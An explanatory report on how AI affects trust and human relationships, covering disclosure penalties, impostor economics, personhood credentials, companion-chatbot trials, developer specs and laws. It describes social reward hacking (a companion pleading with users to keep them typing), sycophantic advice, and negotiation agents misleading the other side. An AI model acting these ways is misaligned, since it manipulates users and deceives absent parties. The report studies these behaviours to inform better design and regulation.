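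People trusted their partner 74% of the time when the partner decided and 62% when ChatGPT decided on the partner's behalf. They were also less fair and less cooperative towards ChatGPT, even though a person would be worse off as a result. Letting the partner personalise ChatGPT's decisions beforehand did not reduce these differences.

But when people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. They did so even though they expected others to use ChatGPT, and participants in this position did hand it about 41% of their decisions. If players had weighted their trust in people and in ChatGPT by that share, they would have trusted about 69% of the time. They trusted more often than that, and seem to have given their partners the benefit of the doubt.

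Jakesch's participants trusted hosts less when they suspected that AI had written their profiles, perhaps because readers can find something suspicious in a profile but not in an anonymous choice in a game. Dvorak's players also had little reason to fear fraud, because a real person was behind every decision and nobody could lose more than the game allowed.

### The penalty for admitting it

People can lose others' trust by being honest about using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

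Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a person had checked the result. It fell most when someone else revealed their AI use.

Whether to disclose AI use depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose trust in a designer starts at 100 and would fall to 82 if the designer disclosed using AI, or to 70 if someone else exposed it. Disclosure loses 18 points for certain, while keeping quiet risks losing 30, so keeping quiet preserves more trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 60%. Since readers can barely tell AI text from human text, many people will conclude that they can keep quiet. Dvorak's participants also used ChatGPT slightly more often when their partners could not see it (41% versus 38%).

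If everyone had to label AI text, people would trust honest writers somewhat less, while impostors would ignore the rule. The University of Arizona notes that this loss of trust may or may not fade as AI becomes more common. Jakesch's first experiment gives some reason to think it could, because people who believed that every host had used AI trusted those hosts as much as hosts who wrote for themselves.

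### How impostors hurt honest strangers

A few impostors can stop people from dealing with strangers who are mostly honest. Suppose a deal with a stranger gains someone 10 if the stranger is honest and costs 40 if not. Then

expected gain = 10 × share of honest strangers − 40 × share of impostors

Suppose a deal gains 10 if a stranger is honest and loses 40 if the stranger is an impostor. If 10% of strangers are impostors, the expected gain is 9 − 4 = 5, and the deal is worth the risk. If 25% are impostors, the expected loss is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The break-even point is 20%. Above that, a sensible person turns every stranger away, so the honest ones lose the deal too.

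At 25%, "most people can be trusted" would still be true. Someone could give that answer in a survey and refuse every offer from a stranger, and the survey would show no change.

Spotting some impostors helps only if people do it accurately enough. Suppose every impostor uses AI to write, no honest stranger does, and readers are equally accurate with both groups. At 52% accuracy, 23.5% of the strangers who seem genuine are impostors, so dealing with strangers who seem genuine still loses money on average. At 58.8%, the accuracy of the simple rule based on nonsense and repetition, the share falls to 18.9% and the average deal gains about 0.5, but readers would also turn away 41% of the honest strangers.

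The stakes matter as well. If someone could lose only 5 to an impostor, dealing with strangers would be worthwhile until two-thirds of them were impostors. People would therefore stop renting flats from strangers long before they stopped discussing football with them. Once they had stopped dealing with strangers, they would have few chances to notice if most of the impostors had gone.

Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. This total includes scams that didn't need AI and leaves out losses that victims never reported. It also doesn't show what share of strangers are impostors, which someone deciding whether to reply to a stranger would need to know.

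### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in The Atlantic in 2023 that governments should treat AI systems that pass for people much as they treat forged money. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his warning that these "counterfeit people" could destroy "not just economies but human freedom itself".

Dennett argued that having to check everyone will do enormous damage to trust, even if people learn to expose counterfeits. He also saw a threat to democracy, which needs citizens' informed consent. Whoever controls the counterfeits can hold people's attention by playing on their fears, and can talk them into views that make them easier to manipulate again. People who see the danger may stop paying attention to anything, which leaves them just as easy to govern without their informed consent. Dennett also feared that the systems could reproduce and so escape control.

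In an extract in the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), Dennett suggests that the law might postpone or even end the danger of counterfeit people. He wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on. He also proposed a watermark for AI output, similar to the hidden pattern that helps machines recognise most currencies' banknotes. Phones and computers would warn users when they detected it. Anyone who removed the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and AI companies would be liable for misuse of their products.

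Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett's proposal was hard to reconcile with his own philosophy. He had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. By that test, a sophisticated chatbot might have real beliefs, so these readers asked what was counterfeit about it. Another reader answered that having beliefs does not make something a person. A chatbot with beliefs could still deceive people by posing as a human, and Dennett's proposal depends only on that deception.

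The comparison with forged money works well for strangers. A shopkeeper who can't recognise forged notes may refuse good ones too, just as people in the impostor example turn away honest strangers. Jones and Bergen also suggest that simulated conversations could undermine the value of real ones. That is less convincing, because a sister's visit doesn't depend on other people's acceptance for its value, as a banknote does, and so loses nothing when a chatbot imitates somebody else's sister. The trial of sycophantic advice gives their suggestion some support, however, since people who talked to the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with human company.

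### Proving that someone is a person

Watermarks work only if whoever runs the AI cooperates, and a swindler can run a model whose weights anyone can download. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, a digital credential that lets people prove they are human without revealing anything else about themselves.

A government might offer a personhood credential to everybody with a tax number, for example. The issuer first checks each applicant in a way that involves the physical world, such as meeting them or examining a document, because AI can't turn up in person. It gives each applicant at most one credential, which they keep on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone produces a cryptographic proof that its owner holds a valid credential, without showing which one. The website identifies the person only by a pseudonym that works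 nowhere else. Even if websites and the issuer pooled their records, they could not use the credential to connect the person's accounts.

A credential limits how many accounts a dishonest person can open, though it does not show that its holder is honest. Suppose a rental site has 75 honest hosts and 25 fake ones, and five swindlers run all the fakes. If each person can have only one account, at most five fakes remain alongside the 75 honest hosts, or about 6% of the total. With the gains and losses from the earlier example, the expected gain from a deal rises from −2.5 to almost 7. The site can also ban a swindler without learning who it is, and the swindler can't simply sign up again.

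Credentials work less well if swindlers can buy or steal them. A credential can show that a person opened an account, but that person may then let AI write their messages. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that forbids verified users from doing this but would struggle to catch them.

### Objections to credentials

Many objections concern privacy and power, and Adler and colleagues raise several themselves. People may fear that someone can trace what they write, even if the credential prevents it, and websites can still track them in other ways. A dishonest website could claim that a user's credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of their passport. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on such documents would exclude them at first.

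A voluntary credential may not stay voluntary. Once most honest people have one, others may suspect that anyone without one has something to hide. Readers might then dismiss an anonymous whistleblower as a bot.

Biometric credentials bring further risks. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that not everyone has an iris to scan, and that people can't change their biometric data after a breach. Companies are already selling such checks. According to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), the iris-scanning company World launched tools in October 2026 that let banks confirm that a customer is human and verify AI agents.

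The digital rights group EFF argues that laws requiring age checks make it normal to show identification across the web, and that cryptography can't fix a bad law. The same argument would apply to any law that made people prove they were human before they could speak. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* describes a petition against building tracking into digital identity systems. A credential that worked as Adler and colleagues describe would meet much of the signatories' concern, but websites and governments might still choose a cheaper system that didn't.

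### National surveys and a possible retreat

In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A Pew Research Center survey in 2023 and 2024 also found 34%. The decline therefore happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and there was no obvious further drop in the first year or so after that. This is not yet reassuring, because AI systems were much less capable then and fewer people used them.

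National averages alone also can't show whether AI has changed trust, because AI, unlike 3G, reached most places at about the same time, alongside many other changes. None of the experiments described here shows that AI changes generalised trust either. They measured how people treated particular hosts, partners or professionals. They didn't test whether meeting fake profiles for a year changes how much someone trusts most people.

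People might also respond to impostors without losing trust in people generally. They could stop answering unknown numbers, call their bank back on the number printed on their card, and rent only from friends of friends. Jakesch and colleagues cite the theory that readers rely most on information that is hard to fake. For example, a Cornell University email address is better evidence that someone attends Cornell than their own claim to. If AI makes self-descriptions worthless, people may rely more on such evidence.

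The experiments give this idea some support. Jakesch's participants shifted their trust from some hosts to others without lowering it much overall, and Dvorak's players kept trusting partners who might have been using ChatGPT. Such a retreat would resemble the bounded solidarity that Ling attributed to mobile phones. Counting how many strangers people reply to, rent from or meet would detect it, though the survey question about whether "most people" can be trusted could easily miss it.

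People who already have many contacts would lose little by dealing only with people they know. Someone who has just moved to a new country may have no friend of a friend with a room to let, and no local email address or work history to show. Adler and colleagues warn that if people come to mistrust digital strangers by default, some groups will suffer more than others. A newcomer who gets no replies would be worse off even if everyone who ignored the messages still believed that most people can be trusted.

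## What AI systems should aim for in their users' relationships

People can adapt to AI, and developers can change how it behaves. An alignment target is a stated aim that developers train or test an AI system to meet, or that a law requires it to meet. Many existing targets concern a single reply, such as whether it is accurate or dangerous. But the effects in the trials often took weeks to appear, and some fell on people who had never used the app.

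Six targets would address those effects. Developers would judge a model by its effects over weeks instead of by first impressions, and would make sure it did not worsen users' contact with other people. The model would affirm users only when warranted and limit its relationship-seeking behaviour. When it wrote or negotiated for someone, it would encourage them to be open about AI authorship if the recipient would care, and it would treat the absent party fairly.

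### When a companion changes what its user wants

Developers usually align an AI system by specifying a goal, called the reward function, and then checking whether the system meets it, often by asking people to rate its replies. Those ratings are the reward signal. Both steps assume that the system doesn't change what people want. That assumption is safe enough for software that sorts invoices, but Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that it fails once someone has a continuing relationship with an AI.

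Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with people's goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other. For example, suppose a woman wants frank advice, and at first she rates a chatbot's frank replies 8 out of 10 and its flattering ones 6. After three months of flattery, she has come to enjoy it, and the scores have swapped. A developer who looked only at her latest ratings would conclude that flattery had been right from the start.

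Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI uses flattery or emotional appeals to win longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. Social reward hacking can also happen without the developer or the user intending it. For example, a companion could learn to plead with users whenever they say goodbye because users who got such pleas kept typing.

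The essay also sets out three dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need. People need to feel competent, so a developer must decide whether an assistant should always give the answer or sometimes let users work it out themselves. People need autonomy, but it is hard to tell a genuine change of mind from undue influence. They also need to feel connected to others, and a companion may partly meet this need while making human connection rarer. Kirk and colleagues don't say how to weigh these needs, so a developer who accepts their whole argument must still decide how to weigh a user's immediate comfort against later loneliness.

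Researchers can measure needs such as competence and autonomy. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD in each case. Neither difference was significant at the end of the break, so the result needs repeating.

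### Twenty sessions instead of one

A developer might have to choose between two versions of a chatbot that differ like the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. If users rate the warmer, relationship-seeking version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after one conversation, a developer who goes by first-session ratings will release it.

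After 20 sessions the warmer version leads by only 4 points, and its users score 6 points higher on separation distress. A second developer waits for these results and combines them:

advantage of the warmer version = 4 − 6w

Here w is how many points of engagement the developer would give up to spare users one point of distress. The warmer version scores 1 point higher if w is 0.5 and 2 points lower if w is 1. The two versions tie when w is two-thirds.

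The choice looked easy after one session, but it is now close. It can't be decided on health grounds, because the two groups' emotional and social health did not measurably differ. There is also no correct value of w, since people may be sad to lose something that was good for them.

To apply this target, a developer would run a randomised trial and record users' ratings after every session, their distress every week, and their loneliness and social contact at the start and end. Such trials are slow, and companies replace models quickly.

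Developers could work around this problem by testing traits instead of whole models. Kirk's team varied one trait by degrees in an existing model, and a finding about how much warmth people tire of may well hold for the next model. A company could also keep a random sample of consenting users on the old version for a month after each release. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need only a few thousand of them to detect small effects.

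### Leaving human contact no worse

French adults who had daily personal conversations with AI ate more dinners alone, and Americans who gave up their assistants saw more of other people. To test a model for such effects, a developer could ask trial participants every day how many people they talked to and for how long, as Zhao's team did.

The developer would have to name in advance the largest acceptable loss of contact and then show that the true loss was very probably smaller, because failing to find a difference would not show that the model was harmless. If the true loss is zero, this takes about 1,600 people in each group for a limit of 0.1 SD and about 6,300 for a limit of 0.05 SD.

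This target concerns the average effect on many users, so it doesn't require an assistant to refuse a request or give a reminder in any particular conversation. Someone who asks for a soup recipe probably doesn't want to be told to phone home instead. Assistants are meant to look things up, and some people are glad to ask fewer favours of their relatives.

Developers could instead make it easier to involve other people. Office workers in one experiment said they would be more willing to consult a colleague who could see their conversation with the AI. Similarly, an assistant could offer to send the recipe to the student's parent and ask what is missing. Developers would need to run a trial to find out whether students would use such a feature.

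### Affirming only when it is warranted

In one experiment, sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with human company. In other experiments, AI that endorsed people's behaviour in a quarrel left them less willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues also analysed the AI's advice and found that the sycophantic version gave advice that was more focused on the user and less considerate of others than the neutral and challenging versions did.

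A test of this target needs conflicts in which outsiders broadly agree about who was at fault. In the forum posts that Cheng and colleagues used, every poster was in the wrong, so a model that criticised every poster would have got a perfect score. A better test would include an equal number of posters who were in the right. A model that always criticised would then be correct only half the time, while one that sided with 20% of the posters in the wrong and 90% of those in the right would be correct 85% of the time.

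In real quarrels, the AI hears only one side and often can't know whether it should affirm the user. It can admit this and ask what the other person would say. It can also comfort someone without agreeing with them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared.

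Most participants in Ibrahim's last study wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic version, so letting users pick a style would leave many of them with flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that prevention depends mainly on developers. But participants expressed that preference after three short exchanges with each version, and first impressions also exaggerated the appeal of warmth in Kirk's trial.

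### Limiting relationship-seeking behaviour

The warmer versions of the chatbot in Kirk's trial claimed to have feelings and life experiences, disclosed things about themselves, joked and showed more personality. Together, these behaviours moved users about 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and about 5 points towards believing that AI is conscious.

Because these behaviours increased separation distress without measurably improving anyone's health, developers have a reason to limit them. But the trial can't show which of them caused the distress. Jokes may be harmless, but a chatbot that describes its childhood is telling the user something false. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists other traits that may be harmful, including the lack of any natural end to the relationship, anxious attachment on the companion's part, and a tendency to make users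 feel protective. These are hypotheses for researchers to test.

Making a companion less warm doesn't always reduce attachment. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, so toning down an extremely effusive companion might make its users more attached. People who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial were also more likely to feel worse afterwards (15.8%, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% for the other versions).

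Developers therefore need to measure separate behaviours instead of overall warmth. INTIMA, a benchmark that Giada Pistilli and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025, does part of this. It presents a model with 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of companionship behaviour and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. All four models in the original study reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

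A high score for reinforcing companionship on the INTIMA benchmark is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish harm, because a kind answer to a lonely person may count as reinforcement and still be the best answer available. The benchmark is more useful for choosing which models to study in a longer trial.

### Users who want warmth or have no one else

The protests over GPT-4o showed that many users want a warm chatbot. Some users, like Vera in Massachusetts, have few people to talk to. If Vera's chatbot kept telling her to call a friend, it would remind her of what she lacked, and she might stop using it and still not have a friend.

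Experts disagree about how far to protect such users from themselves. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) summarises a workshop Stanford held in November 2025 with researchers, AI companies and civil society groups. Participants tended to see companions as practice for human relationships, not a replacement for them. But they disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should foster, how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, and where protection becomes paternalism. Anthropic helped organise the workshop, and OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI took part, so the discussion included companies with a stake in the answers.

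Askell and colleagues give a reason to avoid automatic referrals. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might generalise and come to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

They also suggest choosing a reply by imagining 1,000 different people who might have sent the same message. Suppose the message says that the sender would rather talk to an AI than to other people. Perhaps 700 of the senders have friends and have had a bad week, 200 have drifted away from friends who would be glad to hear from them, and 100 have nobody. Advice to call a friend could help the 200 but hurt the 100. If the chatbot first asks who else is in the person's life, it can find out which group the person is in.

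In a sample reply OpenAI published to a message of this kind, the assistant is friendly and offers to be there whenever the user wants to talk. But it tells the user that they deserve connection with other people before asking anything about their situation. That could sound like a reproach to someone in the group of 100.

Objections about paternalism apply to some of the six targets much more than to others. Paternalism usually means denying adults, for their own good, something they knowingly want. A strict limit on an AI's affection would do that, but a rule against false claims, such as an invented childhood, protects users from deception, and a rule about treating a user's absent sister fairly protects the sister.

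Askell and colleagues propose that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This is a sensible standard, but a companion may already have influenced that reflection. A developer could ask users what they want from a companion before they start using it, and again during a week's break from it, when its influence should be weaker.

The evidence does not support a simple exemption for isolated people either. Ibrahim's team found no sign that having few social ties protected people from the main effects of sycophancy or made them more vulnerable, though the test could have missed a moderate difference. The survey of older adults in Guangzhou suggests that people with fewer connections may benefit more from AI companionship, but no large trial has tested this among people who live alone.

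### Being open about who wrote the message

Friends value a message partly for the effort behind it, and people feel less heard when they believe AI wrote the reply. The experiments behind these findings tested reactions to AI authorship, not the effects of disclosure rules, so they support this target only indirectly.

Recipients would not care about every use of AI. A developer could show people messages, explain how the sender had used AI, and ask whether they would have wanted to know. If 80% said yes for a letter of condolence and 10% for corrected spelling, the AI should bring up disclosure with the sender in the first case but not the second. The developer could then count how often the AI did this.

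People are trusted less when they admit to using AI, so a company that labeled every AI-assisted message would probably lose customers to one that didn't. An AI could reduce the problem by helping the sender contribute more. For example, before drafting a condolence letter, it could ask the sender for a memory of the person who died. The letter would then contain something only the sender could have supplied, and the sender would have less to hide.

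The case for disclosure is stronger when an AI agent deals with the recipient directly, such as by phone, because the recipient may think a person is speaking. Personhood credentials would not show who wrote a message.

### Treating the absent party fairly

An AI can wrong people who aren't its users. In simulated negotiations, Pan and colleagues found that agents misled the other side about twice as often when their user was available to consult. An AI adviser that hears only one side of a quarrel can also harm the other person, who has no chance to reply.

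Developers could search negotiation transcripts for false statements, such as an invented rival buyer. They could also show the other party the full transcript afterwards and ask whether they still thought the process was fair. Participants in Anthropic's market rated their deals as fair without noticing whether they had the weaker model, so asking people without showing them the transcript would reveal little.

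Users may expect an agent to be on their side, and it can be without lying to the other party. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but still may not lie to the other side. Askell and colleagues ask much the same of Claude, which should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. An agent selling a user's bicycle could keep quiet about the lowest price the user would accept, but it could not make up an offer from another buyer.

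This leaves one kind of unfairness in place. A stronger model can get a better price than a weaker one without lying, as happened in Anthropic's market. To prevent that, a developer would have to limit how well the agent served its own user, which is much harder to justify to customers.

### What companies say they aim for

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

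The constitution is more limited on AI authorship. Claude must not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, although users can set up a game in which it plays a human. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. But these honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere statements. If a user asks for a note thanking an aunt for an ugly vase and praising it, Claude isn't lying by writing it, and whether it should help depends on the likely harm. The rules don't give the aunt a right to know who wrote the note.

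A written aim also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and Claude may fall short. Anthropic still found sycophantic relationship advice in conversations from the months after it published the constitution. The constitution doesn't apply to some specialised models.

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for how its models should behave. In October 2025 the company made explicit that models should support and respect users' relationships with other people. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

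OpenAI also tests whether its models follow such rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for the whole Model Spec. OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models since October 2025. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the company's automated graders rated an updated GPT-5 as following its guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

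Human experts found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The automated graders may have been too generous, but the two comparisons used different older models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics.

These tests also measure what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user. A model could recommend seeing friends in every conversation and score perfectly even if its users saw their friends less each month. To detect that, OpenAI would have to track users over time.

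Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hope to detect gradual changes without exposing anyone to harm. They are studying court records of alleged harms and developing long conversations between chatbots and simulated users, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). Developers could eventually run such simulations before releasing a model and might find, for example, that a chatbot grows more possessive after 50 conversations, which a test of single replies would miss. But simulations can't replace trials with people, because a simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer and court records overrepresent the worst cases.

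### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

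California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had passed its own such law several months before California, though American Action Forum's *AI Companions* calls California the first state to enact one.

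China's internet regulator went much further in the draft rules on humanlike AI that it published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave. Companies would also have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors.

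Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This should help someone who receives a call from another person's AI agent. The Act also requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines, and bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But it does not require people who use AI for personal purposes to tell a friend that AI wrote an apology.

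| Target | California | New York | China's draft | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge by effects over weeks | No | No | No | No |
| Leave human contact no worse | Slightly, through break reminders for minors | No | Partly, since companies could not aim to replace social contact | No |
| Affirm only when warranted | No | No | Not directly | No |
| Limit relationship-seeking | Slightly, through disclosure that it is AI | Slightly, through repeated disclosure | Yes, where it is designed to cause dependence | Only for seriously harmful manipulation |
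| Be open about AI authorship | Only the chatbot's own identity | Only the chatbot's own identity | Only the chatbot's own identity | Yes for some public content, no for private messages |
| Treat the absent party fairly | No | No | No | Partly, since they must learn that an agent is an AI |

None of these laws would make a company measure its users' friendships or loneliness after a month. None deals with AI authorship in private messages, and none requires an agent bargaining for its user to be more honest than ordinary fraud law already requires. China's separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated content that people publish online, but not private messages such as an apology to a friend.

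The American laws protect relationships mainly by requiring reminders that the companion is an AI. These reminders help people who have been deceived, but they may do little overall, because most people who are attached to a companion already know it is an AI. In De Freitas and colleagues' trial, people who knew they were chatting with an AI still became less lonely.

The American laws and the Chinese draft also apply to particular kinds of service, while most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant. Linthicum quotes the Stanford report's description of companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that separating AI companions from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy. California's definition depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs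 across many conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose assistants. But a definition based on companionship would still leave out the contact with other people that users lose when they use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets.

American Action Forum worries that differing state laws will fragment the market and make compliance more expensive. A shared trial design could reduce that cost, because a company could submit the same results everywhere. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes regulating AI companions with tools used for drugs and medical devices, which would bring the law closer to the first two targets. Brookings partly bases its case on "vast evidence" that social media and screen time harm children, though the best causal estimates of Facebook's effects are small and come from students and adults.

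Drug regulation is also an imperfect model for chatbots. Unlike an approved drug, a chatbot may change every month, so monitoring it after release would matter more than a single trial beforehand. Recalls would need care too, as the reaction to Replika's removal of erotic role-play showed. A regulator that ordered a harmful companion off the market would have to decide how much notice users should get and who would look after them afterwards.
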